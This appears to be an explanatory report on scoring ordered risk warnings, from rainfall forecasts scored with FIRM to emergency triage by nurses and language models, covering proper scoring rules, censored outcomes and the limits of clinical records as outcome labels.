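Taggart and colleagues built FIRM (Fixed Risk Multicategorical), a scoring method for longer scales. It suits outcomes with ordered grades, such as rainfall totals or the three outcome tiers that Wong and Wong used for emergency patients. Before anyone issues a forecast, the designers of the service choose category thresholds that separate the grades, such as 50 mm and 100 mm of rain in a day. They weight each threshold by how much it matters to be on the right side of it, and choose one α for the whole scale.

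Suppose α is 0.75, which makes a miss three times as bad as a false alarm, and the weights are 1 for 50 mm and 4 for 100 mm. A forecaster who gives no warning before 120 mm of rain has a miss at both category thresholds and pays 0.75 × (1 + 4) = 3.75. One who forecasts very heavy rain on a day that brings 70 mm was right about 50 mm but has a false alarm at 100 mm, and pays 0.25 × 4 = 1. The full set of penalties is a matrix:

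| Forecast | No heavy rain | Heavy (over 50 mm) | Very heavy (over 100 mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 0 | 0.75 | 3.75 |
| Heavy | 0.25 | 0 | 3 |
| Very heavy | 1.25 | 1 | 0 |

Forecasters minimise the expected penalty by choosing the highest level whose probability of being reached or exceeded is above 1 − α, here 25%. The total penalty is a sum with one term for each category threshold, and each term has the same form as the two-level problem. The weight multiplies the penalties for both mistakes, so it doesn't affect which answer is better. Each term's expected value is smallest if the forecaster warns when the chance of passing that threshold is above 25%. A single level satisfies all of these answers because rain can't be more likely to pass 100 mm than to pass 50 mm.

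For example, if the chance of passing 50 mm is 60% and the chance of passing 100 mm is 20%, the expected penalties are 1.05 for no warning, 0.70 for "heavy" and 0.90 for "very heavy". If the chance of passing 100 mm rises to 30%, "very heavy" then has the lowest expected penalty, at 0.80.

The rule can fail if α differs between levels. Suppose a warning of the lower level is justified only above a 90% chance, but a warning of the higher level is justified above 10%. If the chances of reaching the lower and higher levels are 84% and 16% respectively, the forecaster should warn of the severe event but not of the milder one it includes. In a similar example, Taggart and colleagues show that the middle level is worse than either extreme.

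How bad a miss is compared with a false alarm often differs between levels. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, describe an imaginary town on a river. At 3 metres the river floods a causeway, and a miss is about as bad as a false alarm. At 4 metres the primary school has to close, and a miss is three times as bad. At 6 metres a third of the town is cut off, and a miss is four times as bad. The corresponding probability thresholds for a warning are 50%, 25% and 20%. They propose that the forecaster give a probability band for each height and then issue the highest warning that any of the bands calls for. The scorer grades each band separately, so the bands don't have to fit into a single level.

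Taggart and Wilke tried their method on a million simulated days of heat warnings. A forecaster who followed the rule had an average penalty of 0.0333. A second had the same information but lowered all the probability thresholds, for example from 10% to 5%, so she warned too often and averaged 0.0350. A third raised the thresholds, warned too seldom and averaged 0.0352. A fourth followed the rule but had poorer information and averaged 0.0984.

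The score penalises over-warning, but in this simulation over-warning raised the penalty by only 5%, while poorer information tripled it. A well-informed adviser who exaggerates can therefore score better than an honest one who knows less, so the total score alone can't show whether an adviser exaggerates.

### Two sets of rainfall warnings

Taggart and colleagues applied the matrix to real forecasts for 110 places in New South Wales over two years from April 2019. One set came from an automated system and the other from the Bureau of Meteorology's official forecasts, which meteorologists edit by hand. Both gave probabilities a day ahead, which the researchers turned into warning levels with the 25% rule. Of the 78,713 forecasts in each set, these were the mistakes:

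| Forecast and outcome | Penalty | Automated | Official |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning, heavy rain | 0.75 | 259 | 165 |
| No warning, very heavy rain | 3.75 | 37 | 13 |
| Heavy forecast, very heavy rain | 3 | 50 | 36 |
| Heavy forecast, no heavy rain | 0.25 | 199 | 451 |
| Very heavy forecast, no heavy rain | 1.25 | 6 | 80 |
| Very heavy forecast, heavy rain | 1 | 15 | 74 |
| Total penalty | | 555.25 | 567.25 |

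Dividing the totals by the number of forecasts gives 7.05 and 7.21 per thousand. The published text gives 7.2 and 7.4, which doesn't match its own table. It also gives the base rate of very heavy rain as about 0.015%, but 114 cases in 78,713 is 0.14%.

The totals are nearly equal, and the gap could easily be due to chance, since the two systems' daily scores differed on only 32 of the 731 days. But the systems made very different mistakes. Misses account for 87% of the automated system's penalty but only 49% of the official forecasts' penalty. The official forecasts included 877 warnings, about twice the automated system's 433. Thirteen very heavy falls had no official warning at all, compared with 37 that had no automated warning. No heavy rain followed 531 of the official warnings and 205 of the automated ones.

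Which system scores better depends on the penalties the designers chose for misses and false alarms. If a miss were penalised four times as heavily as a false alarm instead of three, the same counts would give the official forecasts a score of 6.72 per thousand and the automated system 7.28. The weights matter as much. The official forecasts do slightly better at the 50 mm threshold alone, and they fall behind only because their errors at 100 mm count four times. With equal weights they would be just ahead. Someone who chose α and the weights after seeing the table could make either system win.

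One way to test for exaggeration is to rescore each system as if it had used a different probability threshold for issuing warnings, while keeping the penalties the same. Taggart and colleagues did this and found that the official forecasts would have done best by warning only when their stated probability was above 34%, which would have cut their penalty by 7%. The automated system would have done best by warning above 16%, which would have cut its penalty by 3%. So near the warning levels, the official probabilities were too high and the automated ones too low. The researchers chose these thresholds after seeing the outcomes, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated, but the direction of each error is still informative. The same check would work on any adviser who states probabilities.

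### Scores that reward bad warning policies

Many warning services report two simpler figures. The detection rate is the share of harms that were preceded by a warning, and the false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that were not followed by harm. For rain over 50 mm, the official forecasts had a higher detection rate than the automated system (66% against 44%) but also a higher false alarm ratio (61% against 47%). An adviser can get a perfect detection rate by always warning and can avoid all false alarms by never warning, so the two figures don't determine when to warn.

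Adding targets can make matters worse. For its fire weather warnings, the Bureau aims each year for a detection rate of at least 70% and a false alarm ratio of at most 40% in every region. Suppose that late in the year a region has 45 correct warnings, 5 misses and 35 false alarms. Its detection rate is 90%, but its false alarm ratio is 44%, which is above the limit. Forecasters can still meet both targets by issuing eight more correct warnings and no more false alarms, even if they fail to warn of 17 other dangerous days. Forecasters who cared only about the targets would therefore warn only when they were nearly certain.

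The critical success index (CSI) divides the number of correct warnings by the total of correct warnings, misses and false alarms. It is popular for rare events because it leaves out the uneventful cases in which nobody warned. But to raise her expected index, a forecaster should warn only when the risk exceeds CSI/(1 + CSI), where CSI is her index so far. This threshold is 17% at an index of 0.2 and 37.5% at 0.6. To raise an index of 0.6, a nurse would therefore have to give no warning for a caller with a 30% risk of dying, even though the relative harms of misses and false alarms justify sending in anyone above 5%.

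The Gerrity score, which some meteorologists recommend for warnings with several levels, gives every constant or random forecast the same expected score. With two levels, a forecaster does best by warning whenever the risk exceeds the base rate. In the New South Wales data, rain over 50 mm had a base rate of 0.67%, so a forecaster trying to maximise the score would warn of heavy rain at a 1% chance. Warnings issued at that chance would produce 99 false alarms for each correct one. The extremal dependence score, which the German Weather Service has used for short-range warnings, is worse because a forecaster can maximise it by always forecasting the event, as its inventors point out.

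Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei (2023), in *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts*, show that some popular measures can't detect exaggeration. They simulated events with true probabilities between 0 and 50%. One forecaster reported the true probabilities, another halved them and the third doubled them. When each forecaster issued warnings at the cut-off that maximised their critical success index, all three scored 0.214. Their average Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.100 for the true probabilities, 0.106 for the halved ones and 0.125 for the doubled ones.

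The best possible critical success index depends only on how the forecasts order the cases, so doubling every probability does not change it. The same is true of the area under the ROC curve, a common measure in medicine, which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen harmless one. These measures show how well an adviser ranks cases, which may be all a triage nurse with one free bed needs to know. But "go now" also implies that the risk is above a certain level, and an adviser can rank every caller perfectly while greatly overstating the risk to all of them.

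### Labels that stand for probabilities

In the rainfall example a higher level means a worse event. On other scales it means that one particular harm is more probable. A nurse might say "stay at home" when the risk of death or intensive care is below 1%, "see a doctor tomorrow" when it is between 1% and 5%, and "go now" above that. The outcome is then a plain yes or no, and the edges of the bands serve as thresholds. At an edge of θ, a false alarm costs θ and a miss costs 1 − θ. If both edges matter equally, the penalties are:

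| Advice | Harm occurs | No harm occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 1.94 | 0 |
| See a doctor tomorrow | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Go now | 0 | 0.06 |

A scorer can apply the same penalties to an adviser who states percentages by noting which band each percentage falls into. Loveday and colleagues used this method to compare labels with percentages for thunderstorms over the tropical seas north of Australia. A specialist team labelled the next day's chance as nil, possible or likely, with band edges at 9.5% and 29.5%. The team's average penalty was about the same as a new automated system's and 0.057 lower than that of the official percentage forecasts, a statistically significant difference.

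A stated percentage can also face a harder test than this, because it implies an answer at every possible threshold. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, credit the basic result to Shuford, Albert and Massengill in 1966 and to Schervish in 1989, and extend it to other kinds of forecast. For a yes-or-no event, every proper scoring rule is a weighted sum of the penalties at single thresholds. When the weights form a smooth curve h(θ), the penalty for a stated probability q is

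S(q) = ∫₀¹ S_θ(q) h(θ) dθ,

where S_θ(q) is θ if q is above θ and no harm occurs, 1 − θ if q is not above θ and harm occurs, and 0 otherwise.

The Brier score gives every threshold the same weight, h(θ) = 2. Suppose a nurse says 20% and the caller is fine. Her forecast is a false alarm for anyone whose action threshold is below 20%, and adding up 2θ from 0 to 0.2 gives a penalty of 0.2² = 0.04. If the caller comes to harm, her forecast is a miss for anyone whose threshold is 20% or higher, and adding up 2(1 − θ) from 0.2 to 1 gives 0.8² = 0.64. These are the same penalties as squaring the error gave earlier.

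If an adviser says only "go now", we can calculate only one term of this sum. With an action threshold of 5%, an adviser who thinks the risk is 6% and one who thinks it is 90% both get a penalty of 0.05 if no harm follows. If they had stated their probabilities, their Brier penalties would have been 0.0036 and 0.81.

The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, which may not suit urgent harms. Half of its weight lies on thresholds above 50%, and almost everyone would call an ambulance at a lower risk of death than that. The logarithmic score puts much more weight on thresholds near 0% and 100%, but it gives an infinite penalty to an adviser who says 0% and is wrong. A scorer can also put most of the weight around the thresholds that matter for the decision. Ehm and colleagues plot the average penalty at every threshold, in what they call a Murphy diagram, so that a single total doesn't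 hide the choice of weights. An adviser whose curve lies below another's throughout does better under every proper scoring rule, but if the curves cross, the ranking depends on the weights.

### Whether the harm came soon

Scoring a forecast over a single time window tests urgency only crudely. Suppose two advisers both give a caller a 20% chance of harm within 72 hours. The first thinks the danger is mostly immediate, with a 15% chance of harm in the first 6 hours and 18% in the first 24. The second thinks it is spread evenly over the three days, which makes the chance 1.7% in the first 6 hours and 6.7% in the first 24. Only the first forecast supports leaving for hospital immediately, but both get the same score at 72 hours.

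Scoring at all three windows can distinguish an adviser who expected the harm early from one who expected it later. If the harm comes in the third hour, the first adviser's average Brier penalty is 0.68 and the second's is 0.83. If it comes in the sixtieth hour, the averages are 0.23 and 0.21. Both advisers have a penalty of 0.64 at the 72-hour window in either case, so the differences come from the shorter windows.

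If an adviser gives a probability for every moment in a period, the scorer can average the Brier score over that period. *Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models* (2025) defines this integrated Brier score as a uniform average over an interval chosen in advance. The continuous ranked probability score, which Lerch and colleagues describe for quantities such as inflation, similarly adds up Brier scores over all possible levels of the quantity. For urgency, a uniform average can give too little weight to the near term. Over 30 days, the first day gets only a thirtieth of the weight, although the case for going to hospital tonight may depend entirely on that day. A scorer should therefore keep the period short or score at a few windows instead.

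The edge of a window is also rather arbitrary. If the nurse warns of harm within 72 hours and it comes after 75, a strict scorer penalizes the false alarm as heavily as if no harm had occurred. FIRM allows smaller penalties for near misses and close false alarms, scaled by their distance from the threshold. With a discounting distance of 12 hours, the nurse would receive a quarter of the usual penalty. However, the best advice then no longer follows from a simple probability threshold, so advisers may find it harder to work out which advice will score best.

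Advisers may also warn early and then change their minds. Taggart and colleagues suggest giving each kind of reversal its own penalty. For their rainfall data, they assumed that withdrawing an early warning was 15 times as bad as warning only at the later time. When warnings one day ahead kept the usual 25% threshold, the best threshold for warnings two days ahead was 35% for the automated system and 40% for the official forecasts. The automated system could warn at a lower probability because its forecasts changed less from one day to the next.

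### Cases lost before the window ends

Some outcomes stay unknown because the record stops too early, which statisticians call censoring. For example, a caller may go abroad the day after speaking to the nurse, leaving no record of whether she was well at 72 hours.

When callers drop out of the records, counting them as safe makes the harm rate too low, and leaving them out can make it too high. Suppose 1,000 callers stay at home and 40 of them come to harm on the first day. At the end of that day, a quarter of the other 960 drop out of the records for reasons unrelated to their health. Of the 720 who remain, 15 come to harm in the next two days. Counting the missing callers as safe gives a three-day harm rate of 5.5%. Leaving them out gives 7.2%, because this removes only people who were unharmed on the first day. The true rate is about 6%, since about five of the missing 240 would have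 come to harm.

The standard correction gives extra weight to the cases still on record. After the first day, each remaining caller counts as 1/0.75, or about 1.33, callers. The 15 later harms therefore count as 20, and adding the 40 early ones gives 60 in 1,000. *An Effective Meaningful Way to Evaluate Survival Models* (2023) explains this as transferring the weight of the lost cases to those whose status is known.

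The scorer applies the same weights to the Brier penalties. Let G(t) be the probability that a case is still on record at time t. For a stated probability q and a window ending at time τ, a case contributes

- (1 − q)²/G(T) if the harm occurred at time T within the window
- q²/G(τ) if the record shows no harm by the end of the window
- 0 if the record stopped earlier.

The scorer then divides the sum by the total number of cases, including the lost ones. *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring* (2019) shows that the result equals, on average, the Brier score that complete records would have given.

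The correction depends on people dropping out for reasons unrelated to the harm. *Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models* warns that the usual estimate of G can be biased when dropping out is related to the harm. For instance, a hospital's own files may lose exactly those callers who die at home, and reweighting the remaining callers can't correct for the missing deaths. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, make the somewhat weaker assumption that dropping out is unrelated to the harm among people with the same recorded characteristics. Older callers may then drop out more often than younger ones, provided the scorer takes age into account. They also show that the weights mustn't come from the forecast being tested. In their experiments, scores that filled the gaps with the forecaster's own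 probabilities sometimes ranked a worse forecast above the true one.

Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues (2022), in *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?*, are less confident about the standard correction. They find that the weighted Brier score can favour forecasts that overstate the harm when many people are still unharmed at the end of a study, which is a problem for a test meant to detect exaggerated urgency. The bias grows at later evaluation times and as more cases drop out, so it should matter little for a 72-hour window if the records run for months. They suggest stopping the integrated score at a point such as the 80th percentile of follow-up time, and they recommend at least 50 to 100 cases for reliable comparisons.

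### Asking for a probability as well

Much of this method is needed because the adviser never stated a probability. The simplest design is to ask for one. Along with the recommendation, the adviser states the harm, the time window, and the probability that the harm will occur in that window if no one acts. The scorer grades the recommendation with the two-level penalties and the probability with the Brier score or another proper scoring rule.

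Scoring only the recommendation can miss misreported probabilities. Another of Taggart and Wilke's simulated forecasters had the same information as the best forecaster and issued the same warnings, but whenever a different probability band would lead to the same warning, he reported that band instead of the one he believed. Both forecasters received a penalty of 0.0333 for their warnings. When the scorer graded all the bands, his penalty was 0.2175 and the best forecaster's was 0.0658.

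The probability alone isn't enough either, because people may act on the words. An adviser could say "about 2%" when asked and still tell the caller to drop everything and run. A scorer can detect this mismatch before any outcome is known by comparing the two answers. If the agreed action threshold is 5%, an adviser who says both "2%" and "go now" has either used a lower threshold or chosen stronger words than her estimate supports. A scorer can also ask a language model the same questions and compare its stated probabilities with its advice.

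It seems wise to ask for the probability before the recommendation, because an adviser who has already said "go now" may pick a number to match. Something similar happened with Australian thunderstorm forecasts. Meteorologists often lowered a stated chance to just under 30% to agree with an outlook of "possible", and over the tropics they raised others to 30%, which put a thunderstorm symbol on the public forecast. Loveday and colleagues found that, for people whose thresholds for acting were between 22% and 29%, the edited percentages were worse than the automated ones the meteorologists had started from.

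Once outcomes are known, the paired answers help show whether the adviser's risk estimates or her advice was wrong. Suppose the threshold for "go now" is 5%, but only 2% of the callers who hear it would come to harm if they stayed at home. If she had estimated their risk at 2%, her estimates were right but her advice was too strong. If she had estimated it at 30%, her advice followed from her estimates, which were too high.

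## Can clinical records supply the outcomes?

Hospitals already record when a patient arrived, which urgency level a nurse assigned and much of what happened afterwards, so a scorer can often find an outcome without collecting new data. But most of these entries record something that staff decided to do, and few record harm itself.

### Matching a triage level to what followed

The scorer links each triage entry to the patient's later records, then chooses which events count as harm, how soon they must happen, and which triage levels count as a warning. In Hong Kong, for example, categories 1 to 3 could count as "act now" and categories 4 and 5 as "you can wait". Each triage decision is then a correct warning, a false alarm, a miss or a correct reassurance. Medical researchers call a miss under-triage and a false alarm over-triage, though they also use these terms when a level is merely less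 or more urgent than the one an expert would have chosen.

An ideal outcome would show that speed mattered and wouldn't depend on anyone's judgement. No recorded event meets both criteria well. The table lists events in a reasonable order, most useful first.

| Recorded event | Does it show that speed mattered? | How far do staff decisions shape it? |
|---|---|---|
| Life-saving treatment within an hour of arrival | Usually, since few such patients could have waited | Staff choose the treatment, mostly in response to severe signs |
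| Death within days | Sometimes, but some patients were beyond help | Very little, apart from the care that prevents it |
| Intensive care, especially an unplanned move from a ward | Often, since the patient got worse after staff had chosen a ward | Considerably, because doctors decide and beds may be short |
| Return visit that ends in admission | Sometimes, but the illness may be new | Considerably, and the patient must choose to come back |
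| Hospital admission | Rarely, since many admissions could wait a day | Heavily |
| Tests, drips and injections | Hardly ever | Almost entirely |

A scorer who distrusts clinical judgement could reasonably rank death first among the outcomes. Any ranking should put admissions and tests last, because they vary with the doctor. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which emergency doctors differed twofold in how often they admitted patients and used tests and treatments.

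Treatment, like admission, can result from the triage level it seems to confirm. A doctor who sees "urgent" on the file may order blood tests and a drip for a patient who would otherwise have gone home with tablets. Hiding the triage level from the people who grade the outcome doesn't help, because they will still see the drip in the file.

Researchers can also measure the delay directly, as *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* does for patients with bleeding around the brain, a torn aorta or a major heart attack, all of which need fast treatment. It compares how long under-triaged and correctly triaged patients waited for doctors to order the key tests and treatments. This can show whether under-triage delayed care, but not how much harm the delay did. The comparison also can't count false alarms, because every patient in it turned out to have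 a dangerous condition.

### Two sets of labels at a Hong Kong hospital

Wong and Wong used both expert labels and outcome labels. Their patients came from Princess Margaret Hospital, whose emergency department had about 114,000 visits in 2023. They picked one day at random from each month of that year and 20 patients from each day, taking slightly more from the rarest categories. Four cases were excluded because of errors in their case numbers, which left 236.

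DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, assigned each patient to one of the five categories in two set-ups. The prompt-only version used the nurse's triage note and the category definitions. In the other, a retrieval system also supplied at most two relevant sections of Hong Kong's triage guidelines and a few similar cases from a store of 3,000 visits in 2024. The model then made separate provisional judgements from the patient's condition, the guidelines and the past cases, and reconciled them.

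The retrieval version matched the expert label exactly for 80.2% of patients and the prompt-only version for 54.2%. Weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.902 for the retrieval version and 0.801 for the prompt-only version. It weights each disagreement by the square of the number of levels between the two ratings. Most of the prompt-only version's errors were over-triage, meaning that it rated the patient as more urgent than the expert did. When Wong and Wong merged the five categories into three bands, the prompt-only version over-triaged 68 patients and under-triaged 4, while the retrieval version over-triaged 30 and under-triaged 3.

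The two expert nurses agreed with each other at 0.887, so Wong and Wong describe the retrieval version's agreement as comparable to that of experts. This is slightly generous, because the model was scored against a consensus, which reduces the effect of each nurse's errors, while the nurses were scored against each other. The past cases also included the categories that the hospital's own nurses had assigned, so the model could learn local habits that the experts shared.

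Wong and Wong had enough follow-up to label the outcomes of 226 patients. They put a patient in the top tier for any sign of life-threatening illness: very abnormal vital signs or reduced consciousness, emergency surgery or similarly intensive treatment soon after arrival, or death before leaving hospital. Patients in the middle tier had none of these but received substantial acute treatment, such as intravenous drugs or a nebuliser, or were admitted. The top, middle and bottom tiers held 13, 117 and 96 patients. Wong and Wong counted the top two tiers as high-severity, and categories 1 to 3 as a warning.

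| | Retrieval version | Prompt-only version | Nurses at triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-severity patients detected, of 130 | 124 | 122 | 117 |
| Top-tier patients called non-urgent, of 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle-tier patients called non-urgent, of 117 | 6 | 8 | 13 |
| Low-severity patients given a warning, of 96 | 19 | 30 | 18 |
| Harm index per 100 patients | 13.7 | 20.3 | 19.5 |

The retrieval version detected significantly more high-severity patients than the nurses did, but the whole difference comes from seven people in the middle tier who needed a drip, a nebuliser, a bed or something similar. The table can't show whether waiting would have hurt them. Neither the retrieval version nor the nurses missed a top-tier patient. Some top-tier patients may have qualified through their vital signs, which were already in the triage note, so flagging them would have required reading the note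 correctly, not predicting anything.

The harm index adds 5 points for each top-tier patient called non-urgent, 2 for each middle-tier patient called non-urgent, and 1 for each low-severity patient given a warning. The nurses' total is therefore 13 × 2 + 18 = 44 points over 226 patients, or 19.5 per 100. The retrieval version's total is 6 × 2 + 19 = 31, and the prompt-only version's is 8 × 2 + 30 = 46.

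No top-tier patient was missed, so the weight of 5 was never applied and the ranking depends on the weight of 2. That weight treats a middle-tier miss as twice as bad as a false alarm, which corresponds to an action threshold of about 33%. If the weight were 3, the prompt-only version would beat the nurses, with a harm score of 54 against their 57. The retrieval version stays ahead of both at any plausible weight, but its lead over the nurses could easily be due to chance. Its harm score was lower than the nurses' for 14 patients, higher for 8, and the same for the other 204 (P = 0.29).

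The ten patients without outcome labels had left without being seen. That is more than the seven patients who account for the difference in detection. If all ten were seriously ill, the nurses' detection rate would be between 84% and 91%, and the retrieval version's between 89% and 96%, depending on how many of the ten each had marked as urgent. Patients who leave are probably less ill than that on average, but this can't be confirmed from the hospital's file.

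### Five million visits in California

Sax and colleagues had far more data, from 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 emergency departments in northern California between 2016 and 2020. Nurses there used the Emergency Severity Index, the most common triage scale in the United States, which runs from level 1 for the most critical patients to level 5. They assign the top levels by how much danger the patient is in, and the lower levels by how many kinds of resource the patient will probably need, such as blood tests, scans or intravenous drugs.

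Five doctors and three nurses wrote rules that a computer could apply to the records. For example, a level 3 patient counted as under-triaged if they received a critical intervention, and as over-triaged if they used fewer than two kinds of resource. By these rules, nurses mis-triaged 32.2% of visits, over-triaging 28.9% and under-triaging 3.3%.

The 28.9% is not a false alarm rate. A level 3 patient who needed only an X-ray counts as over-triaged, but the nurse who chose level 3 was mostly predicting how much work the patient would require, and may never have thought the patient was in danger. Sax and colleagues also give narrower definitions of meaningful error, under which a level 2 or 3 patient counts as over-triaged only if they used no resources before going home. These definitions reduce over-triage to 7.0% of all visits and under-triage to 1.1%.

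The figures for the sickest patients also depend on which levels count as under-triage. Nurses gave level 1 or 2 to 65.9% of patients who went on to have a critical intervention. Among those who had a life-saving intervention within an hour of arrival, 60.9% count as under-triaged, but most of these patients were at level 2, the second-highest level. Only 14.1% of the whole group were at level 3 or below, where the assigned level was most likely to delay treatment.

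Records on this scale can reveal errors that a panel of nurses might share. After adjusting for age, vital signs and other factors, Sax and colleagues found that Black patients had an 18.5% higher relative risk of under-triage than white patients and a 4.6% higher relative risk of over-triage. The outcome label can also be biased if doctors don't order tests and treatments equally readily for both groups, as the comparison assumes. If they ordered fewer tests for Black patients with the same illness, some correct triage levels would look too urgent.

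A smaller study shows how much the choice of outcome affects the score. *The Diagnostic Evaluation of the SINEH Cardiopulmonary Triage Scale* followed 145 emergency patients with chest pain or breathlessness, and counted a high triage level as correct only if the patient went to a coronary or intensive care unit. By that definition, the Emergency Severity Index over-triaged 65.5% of patients. Half of the patients had acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or the threat of one), but only 30.4% went to one of those units. At least about a fifth of patients therefore had a dangerous heart condition but would have counted as over-triaged if a nurse had marked them urgent.

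### When no hospital visit follows

A further problem with advice given by phone or website is that many of the people who receive it never appear in a hospital's records. Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, looked for studies that had followed real primary-care patients who used automated triage. They found four, all of tools that followed fixed rules, and none of machine-learning systems or language models.

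One of the four, by Judson and colleagues, examined a COVID-19 self-triage tool at American primary care practices. The researchers checked whether each patient went to an emergency department within 48 hours. Of the patients the tool had classed as emergencies, 53% did not go.

Some of these patients probably recovered at home, and their urgent recommendations may have been false alarms. Others may have been seriously ill but stayed away because they feared infection or the bill, or may have gone to a hospital whose records the researchers couldn't see. A patient who died at home would also have no emergency visit. The number of false alarms among the 53% could be anywhere between none and all.

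A visit doesn't prove that the urgent recommendation was right either, since the tool had just told the patient to go. Someone with a mild cough who follows the advice looks the same in this record as someone with failing lungs. The measure therefore mixes the accuracy of the advice with the patient's willingness to follow it. The tool's reported sensitivity of 87.5% is also based on only 16 emergency visits, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 98%.

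The other three studies compared the tools with nurses or doctors instead of with outcomes. In a Finnish study, 97.6% of the advice counted as safe although 17.2% was less urgent than the nurse's, because the definition of "safe" allowed some under-triage. In a Dutch study, only 126 of 4,456 app users also had their symptoms assessed by a telephone nurse. Alamoudi and colleagues pooled the three studies and got a safe-triage rate of 91%, with a confidence interval from 32% to 99.5%. They call the estimate exploratory, and such a wide interval is little help for choosing a tool. None of the four studies assessed adverse events.

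Researchers can close part of this gap by phoning patients at the end of the window and by checking death registers and other hospitals' files. They need to follow up everyone, including people whose recommendation was to stay at home. Otherwise they will find most of the false alarms but few of the misses.

### Tests on invented patients

Most tests of AI triage use written cases, which have no later outcome. The best known tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) used 60 cases, each in 16 variants that changed details such as the patient's race and sex, or whether friends had played down the symptoms, for a total of 960 responses. The service had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours,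 or going to an emergency department now.

In cases with a single correct answer, ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (52%) and over-triaged non-urgent cases in 83 of 128 (65%). The over-triage was mostly by one level, and ChatGPT Health never advised a non-urgent patient to go to an emergency department.

The 64 emergency responses came from only four written cases, which described an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), each with and without test results. The asthma cases accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The under-triage rate was 88% for asthma and 16% for ketoacidosis. In a supplementary test with four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, the service made no such errors in 128 responses. The overall rate of 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health would under-triage emergencies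 in general.

Three physicians set the correct answers, using published guidelines and their own expertise. Their answers are probably right for these cases, since guidelines partly reflect what happened to earlier patients and few doctors would tell someone with ketoacidosis to wait two days. But nobody can count how many of these patients would have come to harm, so the test can show that the service departed from medical advice, not whether its implied risk was wrong.

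In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) replied by giving one version of each of the same 60 cases to six other leading models, but not to ChatGPT Health itself. On the four emergency cases, 17% of responses under-triaged the patient when the models got the original prompt, which required a single-letter answer and allowed no questions. The figure rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's own words and let the models answer freely. It was 21% when the models had to answer the rewritten cases with a single letter.

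Every free-text answer that counted as under-triage had told the patient to get care the same day. The scale has no level for that, so the language models acting as judges classified it as "within 24 to 48 hours". Many answers also depended on something the patient should check first, which a single letter can't express. The effect was reversed in an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, where Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges classified it.

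A physician also reassessed 15 disputed answers, and the physician's own choice of urgency fell within the accepted range for only 6 of them. The sample was deliberately difficult, but it shows that experts can disagree about the reference as well as about the models.

Later tests have the same limitation:

- Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, compared six models with the triage levels attached to emergency records. Weighted kappa was between 0.59 and 0.70 when the models had the completed record. When they followed a simulated conversation between nurse and patient and chose when to decide, the best reached 0.295, against 0.887 to 0.943 for three clinicians.
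- *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* used respiratory cases with urgency levels fixed in advance. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash 8 and Grok 4.1 11.
- Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026), from a company that builds clinical software, tested 20 models on 900 synthetic patients. The top scorer, Claude Opus 5.5, missed 1.9% of serious cases and raised the alarm in 27.7% of benign ones, though its lead over the next four models was within the margin of error.

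The result from Srirag and colleagues is also relevant to the Hong Kong study. A finished triage note contains the answers to questions a nurse thought to ask, so a model that reads it starts with part of the work already done. Good results on such notes don't show that the model could question a frightened caller.

The MedSafe-Dx researchers also found a problem with using the diagnosis as an outcome label. They first labelled each patient's urgency by the usual severity of the underlying condition. When they checked 142 cases against a reference based on medical literature, 37 of the labels were wrong. For instance, this method labelled anaemia as benign even in a patient on blood thinners with black stools, a sign of internal bleeding. Cortico Health Technologies replaced the labels with rules based on each patient's symptoms and set ambiguous cases aside. But in the audit, model answers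 were unsafe 27.0% of the time for the cases set aside and 14.8% for those kept, so the new scores probably make the models look safer than they are. Another limitation is that the reference came mostly from AI reviewers.

### Risk estimates pushed to the extremes

None of these tests requires a model to estimate the probability of a recorded harm. Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026) come closer in *TRIAGE*, where they had two language models predict which of 3,228 intensive care patients would die in hospital and compared the predictions with recorded deaths. All the patients were receiving treatment, so their risk of death isn't the risk without action, but death is a clear outcome and staff judgement hardly affects how it is recorded.

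The researchers used the probability that each model assigned internally to the answer "yes" or "no", rather than asking it to state a percentage. When the models answered immediately, their confidence in the chosen answer was spread between 50% and 100%. When they wrote out their reasoning first, their confidence clustered near 100%. For one model, gpt-oss-120b, the lowest confidence for any patient was 99.98%.

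Probabilities like these are useless for deciding when to act. If every patient's risk of death is either below 0.02% or above 99.98%, a hospital that lowers its action threshold from 50% to 5% to be more cautious will not catch any more patients.

Jang and colleagues identify two likely causes. The models' reasoning often ended with a verdict, such as that the patient was likely to die, and the answer then repeated it. This happened in 71.7% of gpt-oss-120b's explanations and 44.1% of Qwen3-14B's. The reasoning also tended to cite evidence for only one outcome. Asking the models to weigh the evidence on both sides helped a little. With risk measured as the share of ten repeated answers that predicted death, gpt-oss-120b's Brier score improved from 0.211 to 0.185 and Qwen3-14B's from 0.519 to 0.507. A forecaster who said 50% for every patient would have scored 0.25.

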